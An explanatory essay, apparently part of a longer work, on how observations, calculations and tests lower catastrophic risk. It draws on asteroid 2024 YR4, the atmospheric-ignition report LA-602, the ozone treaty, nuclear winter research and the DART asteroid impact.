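As with the asbestos test, a measurement can lower the chance of harm only by changing what people do. The 4.3 percent chance of a lunar impact mattered mainly because the debris could endanger satellites. Wiegert, Brown and colleagues (2025) estimated in *The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta* that an impact would dig a crater about a kilometre wide and could throw up to 100 million kilograms of rock clear of the Moon. They estimated a probability of about 1 percent that the asteroid would hit where more than a tenth of that rock would reach Earth within days. Satellites could then take years' worth of ordinary meteoroid impacts at once, perhaps a decade's.

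Barbee, Vavrina and colleagues (2025), in *Space Mission Options for Reconnaissance and Mitigation of Asteroid 2024 YR4*, looked at what space agencies could do if an impact were confirmed. Deflection appeared impractical, but a spacecraft launched between April 2030 and April 2032 could ram the asteroid and break it into small, scattered pieces. A nuclear device launched between late 2029 and late 2031 could do the same.

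Some invented figures show what settling the question would be worth. Let a lunar impact cause 100 units of damage, and let a mission to break up the asteroid succeed four times in five. Launching with no further information averts 0.043 × 0.8 × 100 = 3.44 units of damage on average, so it is worthwhile only if the mission costs less than that. Once astronomers know that the asteroid will hit, launching averts 80 units. The effect of a decisive observation then depends on the price of the mission:

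| Cost of mission | Best plan without the observation | Best plan with it | Probability of impact without it | Probability of impact with it | Value of the observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | Launch | Launch only if a hit is certain | 0.86% | 0.86% | 1.9 units |
| 10 units | Do nothing | Launch only if a hit is certain | 4.3% | 0.86% | 3.0 units |
| 90 units | Do nothing | Do nothing | 4.3% | 4.3% | 0 |

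The value of observing first is the fall in expected cost, counting both damage and missions. Doing nothing has an expected cost of 4.3 units. Observing first, with a 10-unit mission available, has an expected cost of 0.043 × (10 + 20) = 1.29 units. Agencies pay the 10 units only if the asteroid is going to hit, and the 20 units are the expected damage because one mission in five fails. The difference is about 3 units.

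The observation lowers the probability of impact only if the mission is too expensive to launch on a 4.3 percent chance of impact but cheap enough to launch once impact is certain. If the mission is cheaper than that, agencies would have launched anyway, so the observation saves them money but makes satellites no safer. If it is more expensive, they would not launch even if impact were certain, so the observation is worth nothing to them.

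These are the probabilities before anyone makes the observations. All of the reduction in risk comes from the 4.3 percent of cases in which the news is bad and a mission follows. The good news that ESA celebrated in 2026 protected nobody, but in 2025 it would still have been worth paying for a programme that could deliver bad news in time.

A warning is also less useful the later it comes. *2024 YR4* (2026), a search of old survey images for earlier sightings of the asteroid, concluded that waiting until 2028 would leave too little time to prepare a meaningful response. Barbee and colleagues' dates allow more time, since a spacecraft to break up the asteroid could still launch in early 2032. But they found that the best launch dates for a scouting mission fell in late 2028, only months after the asteroid would have come back into view. The change in velocity needed to make it miss the Moon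 would also have grown, from at most 0.22 centimetres per second in November 2028 to as much as 310 about fifty days before impact. Observations with Webb settled the question two years earlier than any ground-based telescope could have.

Astronomers may lose sight of a smaller asteroid before they can tell whether it will hit Earth. De Wit and colleagues imagined a ten-metre asteroid on the same orbit as 2024 YR4. Because telescopes on the ground would have lost it in early February 2025, its estimated probability of hitting Earth would have stayed above 1 percent until someone saw it again. Webb could have followed it into March and ruled the impact out.

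The false alarm had one practical effect. The Space Review's *An asteroid's threatened impact may still impact planetary defense* reports that when the probability passed 1 percent, NASA had to notify other US agencies and two international groups, one of astronomers and one of space agencies. This was the first use of the procedure. Nicky Fox, NASA's head of science, told Congress that it "wrung out some of the kinks", some of which arose because officials were so new to their jobs that NASA had to explain what was going on. If an asteroid is ever on course to hit Earth, this practice may save some time, which would reduce the risk.

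### Asteroid surveys

Astronomers have to find an asteroid before they can measure its orbit. Only the largest asteroids could threaten civilisation, and those are the easiest to see. De Wit and colleagues write that decades of surveys have greatly improved knowledge of the risk from objects a kilometre or more across and shifted attention to smaller ones. Kelly Fast, NASA's acting planetary defense officer, said of the really large ones in February 2026 that "we know where those are", according to The Washington Times.

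These surveys were useful for more than reassurance, because they might have found a large object on course for Earth decades before it arrived. Governments also learned from them where further effort would be wasted.

The search for mid-sized asteroids is less complete. Fast put the number of near-Earth asteroids larger than 140 metres at roughly 25,000, of which NASA had located about 40 percent, leaving about 15,000 to be found. The agency's Inspector General had reported 45 percent the year before. Both percentages are rough because the total includes thousands of objects that nobody has seen. Terp's *Planetary Protector*, a profile of Fast in her old university's magazine, says that asteroids of this size could flatten a state or a small country.

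NASA's main hope for finding them is NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will detect asteroids by their heat, so it can find dark ones that reflect little sunlight. The Washington Times, citing the Inspector General's findings, reports that funding problems had delayed the expected launch from 2026 to 2028 and raised the baseline cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion. In May 2025 Fox told a House hearing that the mission was on schedule to launch as early as autumn 2027 and no later than June 2028. In January 2026 Congress rejected most of the White House's proposed cuts to NASA's budget, and the project kept its funding. As of autumn 2026 the telescope had not yet launched.

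How much the telescope improves safety depends on whether people can act on its discoveries. If a survey has probability s of finding a dangerous asteroid early enough, and people then have probability k of deflecting it, the two together avert a share s × k of impacts. If k is zero, raising s from 0.4 to 0.9 averts no impacts. If k is 0.8, the same improvement raises the share from 32 to 72 percent. A deflector without a survey would avert no impacts either, because nobody would know where to send it.

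In practice k depends partly on the survey, since an early discovery leaves time to build a deflector. A survey also helps with regional impacts even without a deflector, since people can evacuate if they know where and when an asteroid will hit. Evacuation would not work against an asteroid large enough to threaten everyone.

### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

Some dangers exist only if people go ahead with something, and a calculation can remove such a danger by persuading them to stop.

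Physicists on the American atomic bomb project worried that a nuclear explosion might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, and that the energy released would spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, 1946, Los Alamos report LA-602) compared the energy nitrogen fusion would release with the energy the hot air would lose as radiation. The calculated losses were always larger, so a reaction that started would die out. The report still recommended further work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

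LA-602 appeared a year after the first nuclear explosions, so it cannot have made them safer. The earlier wartime calculations could have stopped the first test.

Whether such a calculation lowers the risk depends on what people would have done without it. If the physicists were going to test the bomb unless somebody found a problem, looking for one could only help. If they would have held back without reassurance, a reassuring answer made catastrophe slightly more likely, because it let the test go ahead despite any danger the calculation had missed. The benefits of the test may have justified the added risk.

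### When the argument might be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a way to estimate the danger that a calculation has missed. A report that puts a catastrophe at one in a billion gives the probability only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

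In their example, the report's probability is 10⁻⁹, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The first term is 10⁻⁹ × 0.999, or almost exactly one in a billion. The second is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

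Claiming a smaller probability hardly lowers the estimated risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, discussing whether the Large Hadron Collider could make a dangerous black hole, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. If the chance of a flaw and the danger if there is one stay the same, the formula still gives a risk of one in a million.

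A 1 in 1,000 chance that the report has a serious flaw is, if anything, too low an estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospitals get drug doses wrong about 1 to 2 percent of the time, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. Ord and colleagues distinguish calculation errors like these from models that leave something out and background theories that are wrong.

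Los Alamos relied on a bad model eight years after LA-602, when it tested the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb in 1954. The bomb's designers were expert physicists who knew the problem was dangerous, but they left out reactions involving lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, and the bomb yielded 15. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of the crew.

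A safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an accelerator on Long Island, estimated the risk that it would turn the planet into an exotic form of matter at less than two in a billion per year. The analysis took about 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3 percent chance of a mistake somewhere. Five years after the accelerator began running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the analysis. The argument relied on the Earth having survived natural collisions, but nobody would be here to notice if it hadn't. The same caution applies to treating the atmosphere's survival since 1945 as proof that LA-602 was right.

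Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected estimate, below one in a trillion per year, was lower than the flawed one. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion. The method is weakest here because its result depends heavily on P(X | not A), the danger if the argument fails, which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest part to estimate. If that probability is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total falls from one in a million to about two in a billion. The formula is more useful for showing that a tiny figure is unsupported than for finding the right one.

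They answer several other objections. When the claimed probability is one in a billion, doubt about the argument will usually raise the estimate because almost any alternative is higher, though in principle it could also lower it. The method does not forbid every action. It allows dropping a pencil, for example, because not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world. They also apply the method to their own reasoning. Even with a 90 percent chance that this reasoning is wrong and reports deserve to be taken at face value, the combined estimate would be about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

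They suggest independent checking as a remedy. If a second argument shares no assumptions with the first, the conclusion loses its support only if both fail, and a second team repeating a calculation will catch many of the first team's mistakes. Three groups separately measured 2024 YR4's position in the Webb images for this kind of reason, and their measurements agreed.

Checking follows the same rule as observing an asteroid. Suppose physicists run a perfect check of the one-in-a-billion report before a scheduled test. With a probability of 0.999, the check finds nothing wrong, and credence in catastrophe falls from one in a million to one in a billion. With a probability of 0.001, it finds a flaw, and credence rises to one in a thousand. The average is still one in a million. If the physicists would go ahead regardless, the probability of catastrophe also stays at one in a million. But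 if they would cancel the test on finding a flaw, it drops to about one in a billion as soon as they commit to the check.

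## Theories that change what governments do

A scientist who discovers a danger usually has to persuade other people to stop causing it, because most dangers come from what industries, consumers or armies do. The physicists who worried that the first atomic bomb test would ignite the atmosphere were an exception, since they could have cancelled the test themselves. In 1974 two chemists calculated that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy part of the ozone layer, and by 1996 rich countries had almost stopped making the main ones. In 1983 five scientists calculated that smoke from a nuclear war could freeze the continents in summer. The world's nuclear arsenals have since shrunk by more than four-fifths, but people still dispute whether the calculation had much to do with it.

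### From a calculation to a ban

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. Most of it lies between about 15 and 30 kilometres above the ground, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Industry liked chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) because they don't burn, aren't poisonous and react with almost nothing. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, wondered where these gases ended up. They concluded that nothing near the ground breaks CFCs down, so the gases drift upwards for decades until strong ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. Each atom then destroys ozone in two steps:

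Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second step frees the chlorine atom to start again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. In *What would have happened to the ozone layer* (2009), Newman, Oman and colleagues credit Molina and Rowland's paper in *Nature* with first proposing that CFCs deplete ozone. Nobody had measured any loss when that paper appeared.

People began to act on the argument anyway. American shoppers bought fewer aerosol sprays, and Oregon's legislature voted in 1975 to ban those containing CFCs. The US National Academy of Sciences broadly endorsed the theory in 1976, and in 1978 the federal government banned CFCs from most spray cans. Sweden, Norway and Canada adopted similar limits. Spray cans were the easiest use to give up because manufacturers could switch cheaply to other propellants or a hand pump. CFC use in refrigerators, foams and solvents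 kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world production of CFCs was back near its 1974 level.

The US National Academy of Sciences raised its estimate of eventual ozone loss from about 7 percent in 1976 to about 16 percent in 1979, then lowered it to between 2 and 4 percent in 1984 as chemists measured the reactions better. Governments still signed the Vienna Convention in March 1985. The convention recognised ozone depletion as a global problem, according to the World Meteorological Organization (2025), but did not require countries to cut ozone-depleting chemicals.

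Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about a third since the early 1970s. Molina and Rowland had predicted ozone loss around the world, most of it much higher up, but not an Antarctic hole. In 1986 Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed that reactions on icy clouds, which form only in extremely cold air, were turning chlorine into a form that attacks ozone when sunlight returns. Research aircraft flew into the hole in August and September 1987 and found the chlorine compounds this explanation required.

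Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, about two weeks before the scientists announced those results. It committed countries to halving their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the negotiators deliberately did not discuss the ozone hole because nobody could yet explain it. Once scientists had explained it, governments went much further. In London in 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the date for rich countries up to 1996. Poorer countries got later deadlines and money to help meet them. By November 2026, according to the UN's Ozone Secretariat, countries had phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances.

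### The world avoided

To estimate what the bans prevented, Newman and colleagues used a computer model of the atmosphere in which chemistry, sunlight and winds affect one another. They compared a future under the treaty with a "world avoided" in which the use of ozone-depleting substances grows by 3 percent a year. In the world avoided, 17 percent of the ozone present in 1980 was gone by 2020, and 67 percent by 2065. *What would have happened to the ozone layer* reports very large losses at every latitude. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics held steady until the early 2050s, then collapsed within a few years because the air had become cold enough for the kind of reactions that cause the Antarctic ozone hole. By 2060, summer levels of skin-burning ultraviolet light had more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes.

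CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, and the blog review *It's official* points out that the simulation left out their effect on sea temperatures. In 2021, Paul Young and colleagues estimated that without the treaty the world would have been about 2.5°C warmer by 2100. The CFCs themselves would have caused 1.7°C of that warming, and the rest would have come from plants absorbing less carbon dioxide because of ultraviolet damage. Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues (2015) studied what the treaty had already achieved, and calculated that without it the Antarctic ozone hole would have been about 40 percent larger by 2013.

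The chemistry in these models is solid, but the scenario behind the largest numbers is unrealistic as a forecast. It assumes that for ninety years nobody would have responded to rising skin cancer and a disappearing ozone layer, when someone would have acted long before 2065. The 67 percent figure therefore shows how much damage uncontrolled emissions could have done. How much of that damage the treaty prevented depends on how late and weak the response would have been without it.

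The ozone hole's size in any one year is a poor test of the treaty. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. According to the US atmospheric agency NOAA (2026), the next year's hole averaged 9.6 million square miles, the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, because the winds circling Antarctica were unusually powerful. Paul Newman estimated that it would have been another 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals, which the treaty has reduced, had still been at their peak levels of 2000.

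Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, separated the treaty's effect from the weather's by comparing ozone changes at each height and month with the pattern that models produce when the chemicals decline. They concluded with about 95 percent confidence that this decline explained the recovery they saw.

The UN's 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. Those dates may slip, and The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) puts recovery of the Antarctic hole in the 2070s. The full next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

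### What the theory added

Several things were necessary for the phase-out to happen when it did. Asking what would have happened without each of them gives a better idea of the theory's role than dividing the credit.

Without Molina and Rowland, someone else would probably have connected CFCs to ozone loss within a few years. James Lovelock had already found CFCs in air far from any factory, and in 1974 Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone independently worked out that chlorine could destroy ozone in a repeating cycle, though they were considering chlorine from rockets and volcanoes. The British team would also have found the hole without any theory, since their station had been measuring ozone since the 1950s, but few chemists would have studied chlorine in the stratosphere by then. Because of the theory, researchers had eleven years of laboratory work to draw on, and they explained the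 hole within about two years.

So the theory mostly made governments act sooner. If CFC use had been growing at 3 percent a year, a ten-year delay would have released about eleven and a half years' worth of emissions at the starting rate, and annual use would have ended a third higher. The most common CFCs stay in the air for fifty years or more, so much of that extra chlorine would still be there today. Ten years is only a guess, though. If another chemist would otherwise have published the same argument in 1976, the 1974 paper brought action forward by perhaps two years.

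The discovery of the ozone hole probably mattered more for how strict the Montreal Protocol became than for whether it was signed. Halving CFC use, as the treaty first required, would have slowed the build-up of chlorine without stopping it. Governments agreed to a complete phase-out after scientists had shown that the hole was real and what caused it.

Substitutes made the phase-out affordable, but they were partly a result of the theory too, because a company has little reason to develop a more expensive refrigerant unless it expects the cheap one to be restricted. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, cut back its search for replacements around 1980, when new regulation looked unlikely. It resumed the search in 1986, when regulation looked likely again, and said that replacements could be ready in about five years if there was a market for them.

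Without a treaty, national bans would have had limited effect, because CFCs from any country mix through the whole atmosphere. Stolarski told NASA Earth Observatory that the Montreal Protocol worked better than he had expected. In 1974, even someone certain that the theory was right should have put the chance of a successful phase-out well below 100 percent.

### Telling influence from coincidence

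A policy adopted after a theory appears was not necessarily caused by it. Four checks help determine whether it was, and the ozone theory does well on each.

If a theory changed what governments do, someone should be able to point to a decision that depended on it. The Montreal Protocol limits the total tonnage of each group of chemicals, with each chemical's tonnage multiplied by its "ozone depletion potential", an estimate of how much ozone a tonne of it destroys compared with a tonne of a standard CFC. Chemists calculate that number from the theory of ozone depletion, and it is hard to see why governments would have put it in a treaty without that theory.

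The timing should also fit. The American spray can ban came four years after the 1974 paper and seven years before anyone reported the ozone hole, so the hole's discovery can't have prompted the ban.

A popular rival explanation is that DuPont wanted a ban so it could sell patented replacements. That may help explain why the company supported international limits from 1986, but it had opposed regulation for most of the previous decade, including when the United States restricted spray cans.

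Finally, there should be a believable account of what would have happened without the theory. In this case, CFC use would plausibly have kept growing until somebody explained the ozone hole, which might have taken until the 1990s.

None of these checks is decisive alone. A politician can cite a theory to justify a decision already made for other reasons, and a theory can influence decisions without leaving any record. The checks are more convincing together, especially when the policy has details that only the theory explains.

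### Nuclear winter

The 1983 paper on nuclear winter is known as TTAPS, after its authors Richard Turco, Owen Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan. Paul Crutzen and John Birks had pointed out the year before that fires after a nuclear war would make enormous amounts of smoke. The TTAPS team took a list of possible wars and estimated how much smoke and dust each would produce, how long the particles would stay in the air and how much sunlight they would block. They then calculated the resulting temperature on the ground.

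In the study's simulations, a war using several thousand megatons reduced average light to a few percent of normal and inland temperatures to between −15 and −25°C. About 100 megatons, under 1 percent of the world's arsenal at the time, might be enough if the bombs fell on city centres, where there is a lot to burn. If these results were right, a country that launched a successful surprise attack could still destroy itself.

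Their one-dimensional climate model represented a single column of air, so it left out the winds that carry warmth from the oceans to the land. Later in the 1980s Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model and found much milder cooling, which people nicknamed "nuclear autumn". Further work partly reversed that correction. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues used a model that included the deep ocean and the upper atmosphere. They found that sunlight would heat the smoke and lift it above the rain that would otherwise wash it out, so 150 million tonnes of smoke would cool the world by an average of 7 to 8°C for years. In 2019 a study by Joshua Coupe and colleagues again found freezing summers across much of the Northern Hemisphere. Schiff's *Nuclear Winter Update* describes that study as a replay of TTAPS with modern climate models and an updated threat.

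Most of these studies assume a given amount of smoke at a given height, and that assumption is their most doubtful part. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated the fires themselves for a war between India and Pakistan, and found that little soot would rise high enough to matter. Robock and others replied that Reisner's team had assumed too little fuel. Ross (2025) reports in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that scientists are still divided.

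The US Congress asked for an independent review, which the National Academies published as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee confirmed that smoke in the stratosphere could last for years and disrupt the climate, but it did not forecast how severe a nuclear winter would be. It did no modelling of its own and did not link particular wars to particular outcomes. It found that uncertainty grows at every stage from the choice of targets to the effects on society, and that existing fire models are often inadequate for burning cities.

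The committee also criticised the scenarios in earlier studies. Many assumed tens of thousands of warheads, far more than exist now, and some assumed that countries would fire all their warheads, when the committee thought about half was more likely. The committee suggested that future studies model wars with 2,000, 400 and 150 warheads, as well as a single detonation. At the launch, its members advised researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the "realm of possible outcomes", according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*.

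### Did it change anyone's mind?

The best evidence that nuclear winter research influenced policy comes from statements by Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan. In a 2000 interview, Gorbachev said that Soviet and American models of nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus" to act. Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov had run their own simulations in Moscow, and Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who promoted the work, became one of Gorbachev's advisers. Reagan told the *New York Times* in February 1985 that reputable scientists thought nuclear war might leave no winner, and he mentioned volcanic eruptions that had brought snow in July.

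But a remark made fifteen years later is weak evidence of what caused a decision, particularly when it reflects well on the speaker. Gorbachev had several other reasons to want fewer weapons. Military spending was straining the Soviet economy, and he had seen from the Chernobyl accident in 1986 what even a small release of radiation could do. Soviet officials also found nuclear winter useful in their campaign against new American missiles in Europe, so their public enthusiasm for it is poor evidence of what they believed.

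Reagan feared nuclear war before Sagan and his colleagues presented their theory to the public. He had said in 1982 that nobody could win such a war. On 10 October 1983, three weeks before their presentation, he watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it left him greatly depressed.

The American government's official response is easier to trace. In a report to Congress in March 1985, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger treated nuclear winter as a further reason for deterrence and Reagan's missile defense programme, both of which the administration already supported, rather than for disarmament. The historian Lawrence Badash, in *A Nuclear Winter's Tale* (2009), found little sign that the theory changed American policy. Interest in nuclear winter later faded. *Reevaluating the Unthinkable*, published by defensehub, summarises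 a 2024 report in which researchers at Johns Hopkins University argue that the US security community now neglects the risk.

The numbers of weapons also don't fit well with the idea that nuclear winter research led to arms cuts. The American stockpile peaked in 1967 and was already about a quarter smaller by 1983, while the Soviet one kept growing until about 1986. The first treaty to eliminate a whole class of nuclear missiles, in 1987, covered only a few percent of the warheads, and most of the reductions came after the Cold War ended. Sagan had proposed cutting arsenals below the level that could cause a nuclear winter, which he put very roughly at 500 to 2,000 warheads. The 1991 START treaty allowed each side about 6,000 strategic warheads under its counting rules. No arms treaty contains a limit that depends on nuclear winter theory in the way that limits based on ozone depletion potential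 depend on ozone theory.

Nuclear winter therefore does much worse than ozone on the four checks. Two leaders mentioned it, but no known decision depended on it, and everything that happened has good rival explanations. Gorbachev would plausibly have sought the same agreements even if nobody had thought of nuclear winter.

The expected effect is still not zero. Suppose the chance of a major nuclear war over the following decades was 10 percent, and there is a one in ten chance that the theory made leaders cautious enough to cut that risk by a twentieth. The expected reduction is 0.1 × 0.05 × 10% = 0.05 percentage points, or one chance in 2,000, which would be a very large effect for a handful of papers.

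The estimate also has to account for possible harm from the theory. Sagan considered whether a country might plan a first strike just small enough to avoid a nuclear winter, leaving its victim unable to retaliate heavily without causing one. If the theory were half as likely to have raised the risk of war by a twentieth as to have lowered it by the same amount, the expected benefit would fall by half. All of these figures are invented, and nobody has good ones.

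An argument can also have an effect even if it is wrong. If TTAPS exaggerated the cold, leaders who believed it would still have had more reason to avoid war. But this caution may not last. When Thompson and Schneider published milder results, people who already distrusted the warning could dismiss the whole subject, even though the milder effects might still have caused mass starvation. People may survive a nuclear winter by producing food without much sunlight, but that requires different preparations.

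### Was the treaty the real safeguard?

Someone who believes only deployed safeguards reduce risk could accept this history and say it proves their point. The ozone theory led to a treaty and emissions fell, but the nuclear winter theory led to no treaty of its own, and it is hard to find anything it changed. On this view, the Montreal Protocol was the deployed safeguard that reduced the risk, and the 1974 paper merely preceded it.

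The objection is right that a theory isn't enough. If the negotiations had failed, Molina and Rowland's work would have prevented little of the damage, and CFC production was rising again before 1987. But some people stopped buying spray cans before any government required it, so the theory reduced emissions before the treaty was in force. The treaty also couldn't have worked without the theory. It is essentially a list of chemicals with limits and dates, and governments needed the chemistry to know which ones to include.

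Mistakes in that knowledge still weaken the safeguard. The negotiators exempted ozone-depleting substances that factories use as ingredients for other chemicals, because they thought only about 0.5 percent would escape and that production would decline. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes a study in *Nature Communications* which estimates that about 3.6 percent escapes and that this use grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024. At current rates, the leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery at mid-latitudes by about seven years. The treaty applies in every country, but it won't stop those emissions unless governments act on the new estimate.

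## What a successful prototype changes

Protection against an asteroid requires a working machine, whereas chemists could protect the ozone layer by persuading governments to ban certain products. Engineers had long calculated that a spacecraft could push an asteroid off course by ramming it, a method called kinetic impact. Nobody had tested such a spacecraft until 2022, when NASA's Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) tried the method on an asteroid that posed no threat to Earth.

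### Ramming Dimorphos

The target, Dimorphos, is about 151 metres across and used to orbit a larger asteroid, Didymos, every 11 hours and 55 minutes. NASA chose a moon because the effect of a small push would be easy to measure. The pair dims slightly whenever one body passes in front of the other, so telescopes on Earth can time the orbit and detect a change within days.

NASA required DART to change the orbital period of Dimorphos by at least 73 seconds. Dimorphos completes about 60 orbits in a month, so a 73-second change would add up to a tenth of an orbit in that time, which telescopes could detect with confidence. An analysis during the flight found that any hit, even a glancing one, would meet this requirement.

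Hitting the asteroid was harder because DART's camera could not tell its target, the moon Dimorphos, apart from Didymos until 73 minutes before impact, and the signal delay and speed of approach ruled out steering from the ground. The spacecraft's own software took control four hours before impact and turned the spacecraft towards Dimorphos with 50 minutes left, when it was still some 18,000 kilometres away. On 26 September 2022, the 579-kilogram spacecraft struck within 25 metres of Dimorphos's centre at 6.1 kilometres per second.

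DART shortened the asteroid's orbital period by 33 minutes, compared with the about seven minutes expected if the spacecraft had just buried itself in the rock. Astronomers timed the new orbit separately with telescopes and radar, and the results agreed.

### The push from the debris

The extra 26 minutes came mostly from rock that the impact threw back into space. Debris flying one way pushes the asteroid the other way, as a gun recoils when it fires. The momentum enhancement factor, β, measures this effect. It is the momentum the asteroid gains divided by the momentum the spacecraft brings:

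β ≈ MΔv / mU

M is the asteroid's mass, Δv is its change in speed, and m and U are the spacecraft's mass and speed. With no debris, β is 1. If β is 3, the debris adds twice as much push as the spacecraft does.

The 579-kilogram DART spacecraft hit the asteroid Dimorphos at 6,100 metres per second, with a momentum of about 3.5 million kilogram-metres per second. *Momentum Transfer from the DART Mission Kinetic Impact on Asteroid Dimorphos* reports that the impact slowed Dimorphos by 2.7 millimetres per second. Calculating β, the ratio of the momentum transferred to the asteroid to the momentum of the spacecraft, also requires the asteroid's mass, which was unknown. DART's pictures gave its volume, about 1.8 million cubic metres, but not its density. If Dimorphos is as dense as the researchers assumed Didymos, the larger asteroid it orbits, to be, at 2,400 kilograms per cubic metre, its mass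 is 4.3 million tonnes and β is about 3.3. Their fuller calculation, which allows for the angles of the impact and the debris, gives 3.61. Across all the densities they thought plausible, β ranges from 2.2 to 4.9.

Later work points to the bottom of that range. NASA reported in March 2026 that astronomers had measured a tiny change in the whole pair's path around the Sun, which implied a β of about two. The measurement took two and a half years of observations, including 22 in which volunteers watched the asteroid pass in front of a star. The same study put the density of Dimorphos at about 1,540 kilograms per cubic metre, according to La Nación's *La NASA logra lo impensado*.

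Song, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DART ejecta reveal the recoil momentum budget of a kinetic impact*, reached a similar answer from pictures of the debris. They simulated about a million particles moving under gravity and sunlight, and adjusted the starting conditions until the simulated images matched those from the Hubble telescope and from a small Italian spacecraft that flew past minutes after the impact. Adding up the particles' momentum gave a β of 2.13, give or take 0.19. They used the measured change in speed only after that, to calculate a density of about 1,435.

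Revising β didn't change how far the asteroid moved. If the asteroid is lighter, a smaller push from debris is enough to account for the same 33-minute change. But a planner who applied the early estimate of 3.6 to an asteroid of known mass would expect about 70 percent more push than a β of 2.13 would deliver.

Song and colleagues also found that the brightest debris was a poor indicator of the strength of the push. Pieces moving faster than one metre per second made up 4 percent of the ejected mass but supplied 71 percent of the extra momentum.

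### Hera's first look

The European Space Agency launched Hera in October 2024 to find out what DART had done. ESA's *Hera approaches Dimorphos* (2024) says the aim is to turn one experiment into a "well-understood and potentially repeatable" technique. The mission's scientists presented their first findings on 25 November 2026.

Scientists had debated whether the 2022 impact on the asteroid Dimorphos left a crater, changed the asteroid's shape or did neither. IT-Online's *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact* (2026) quotes Hera's principal investigator, Patrick Michel, as saying that all three turned out to be true. The struck face is now a flattened crater spanning the asteroid's full width, while the boulder fields elsewhere look as they did in 2022. Dimorphos is tumbling, and hundreds of boulders a few metres across are orbiting it and its larger companion,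 Didymos. Anyone sending a second spacecraft to finish an incomplete deflection would have to plan for boulders like these.

The crater is a reason for some caution about the simulated debris. Song and colleagues inferred a crater between 64 and 96 metres across, well short of the asteroid's width. That figure describes the crater before loose material settles, so it may still be compatible with the simulated debris. Hera's images are also still coarse, at about three metres per pixel according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater* (2026).

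Hera has yet to make the most important measurement, the mass of Dimorphos. If it is about 2.6 million tonnes, the low estimate of β is right, and if it is 4.3 million, the original estimate of 3.6 is right. Hera is due to move to within 13 kilometres in December and to release two small satellites in January 2027, one with a radar for studying the asteroid's interior.

Hera should also show whether DART tilted the orbit of Dimorphos. *Hera observes asteroids as DART reveals more about its destination* (Luinstra, 2025) describes a study that tracked 104 boulders leaving at up to 52 metres per second. Most flew off in one group, probably because a solar panel had smashed a large boulder just before the spacecraft's main body hit. They left sideways, so they would have pushed Dimorphos sideways too. That would be a nuisance in a real deflection, because nobody could predict the sideways push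 without knowing which boulder the spacecraft would hit.

### Better forecasts, no spacecraft

Before the test, simulations allowed for any β from 1 to 6. DART ruled out the low end of that range for at least one asteroid, which makes a future mission easier to plan. Suppose space agencies need to change the speed of a lone asteroid like Dimorphos by 10 millimetres per second. If they can count only on the spacecraft's momentum (β = 1), each DART-sized impact supplies about 1.4 millimetres per second, assuming the lower mass, so they need eight. If debris doubles the push (β = 2), they need four. In an emergency, that difference could decide whether they can build and launch enough spacecraft in time.

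The engineers also learned that their software could find and hit a small asteroid that nobody had seen up close. Rahil Makadia, who led the study of the pair's solar orbit, told Smithsonian Magazine that people can "more confidently" say they are able to push an asteroid away from Earth.

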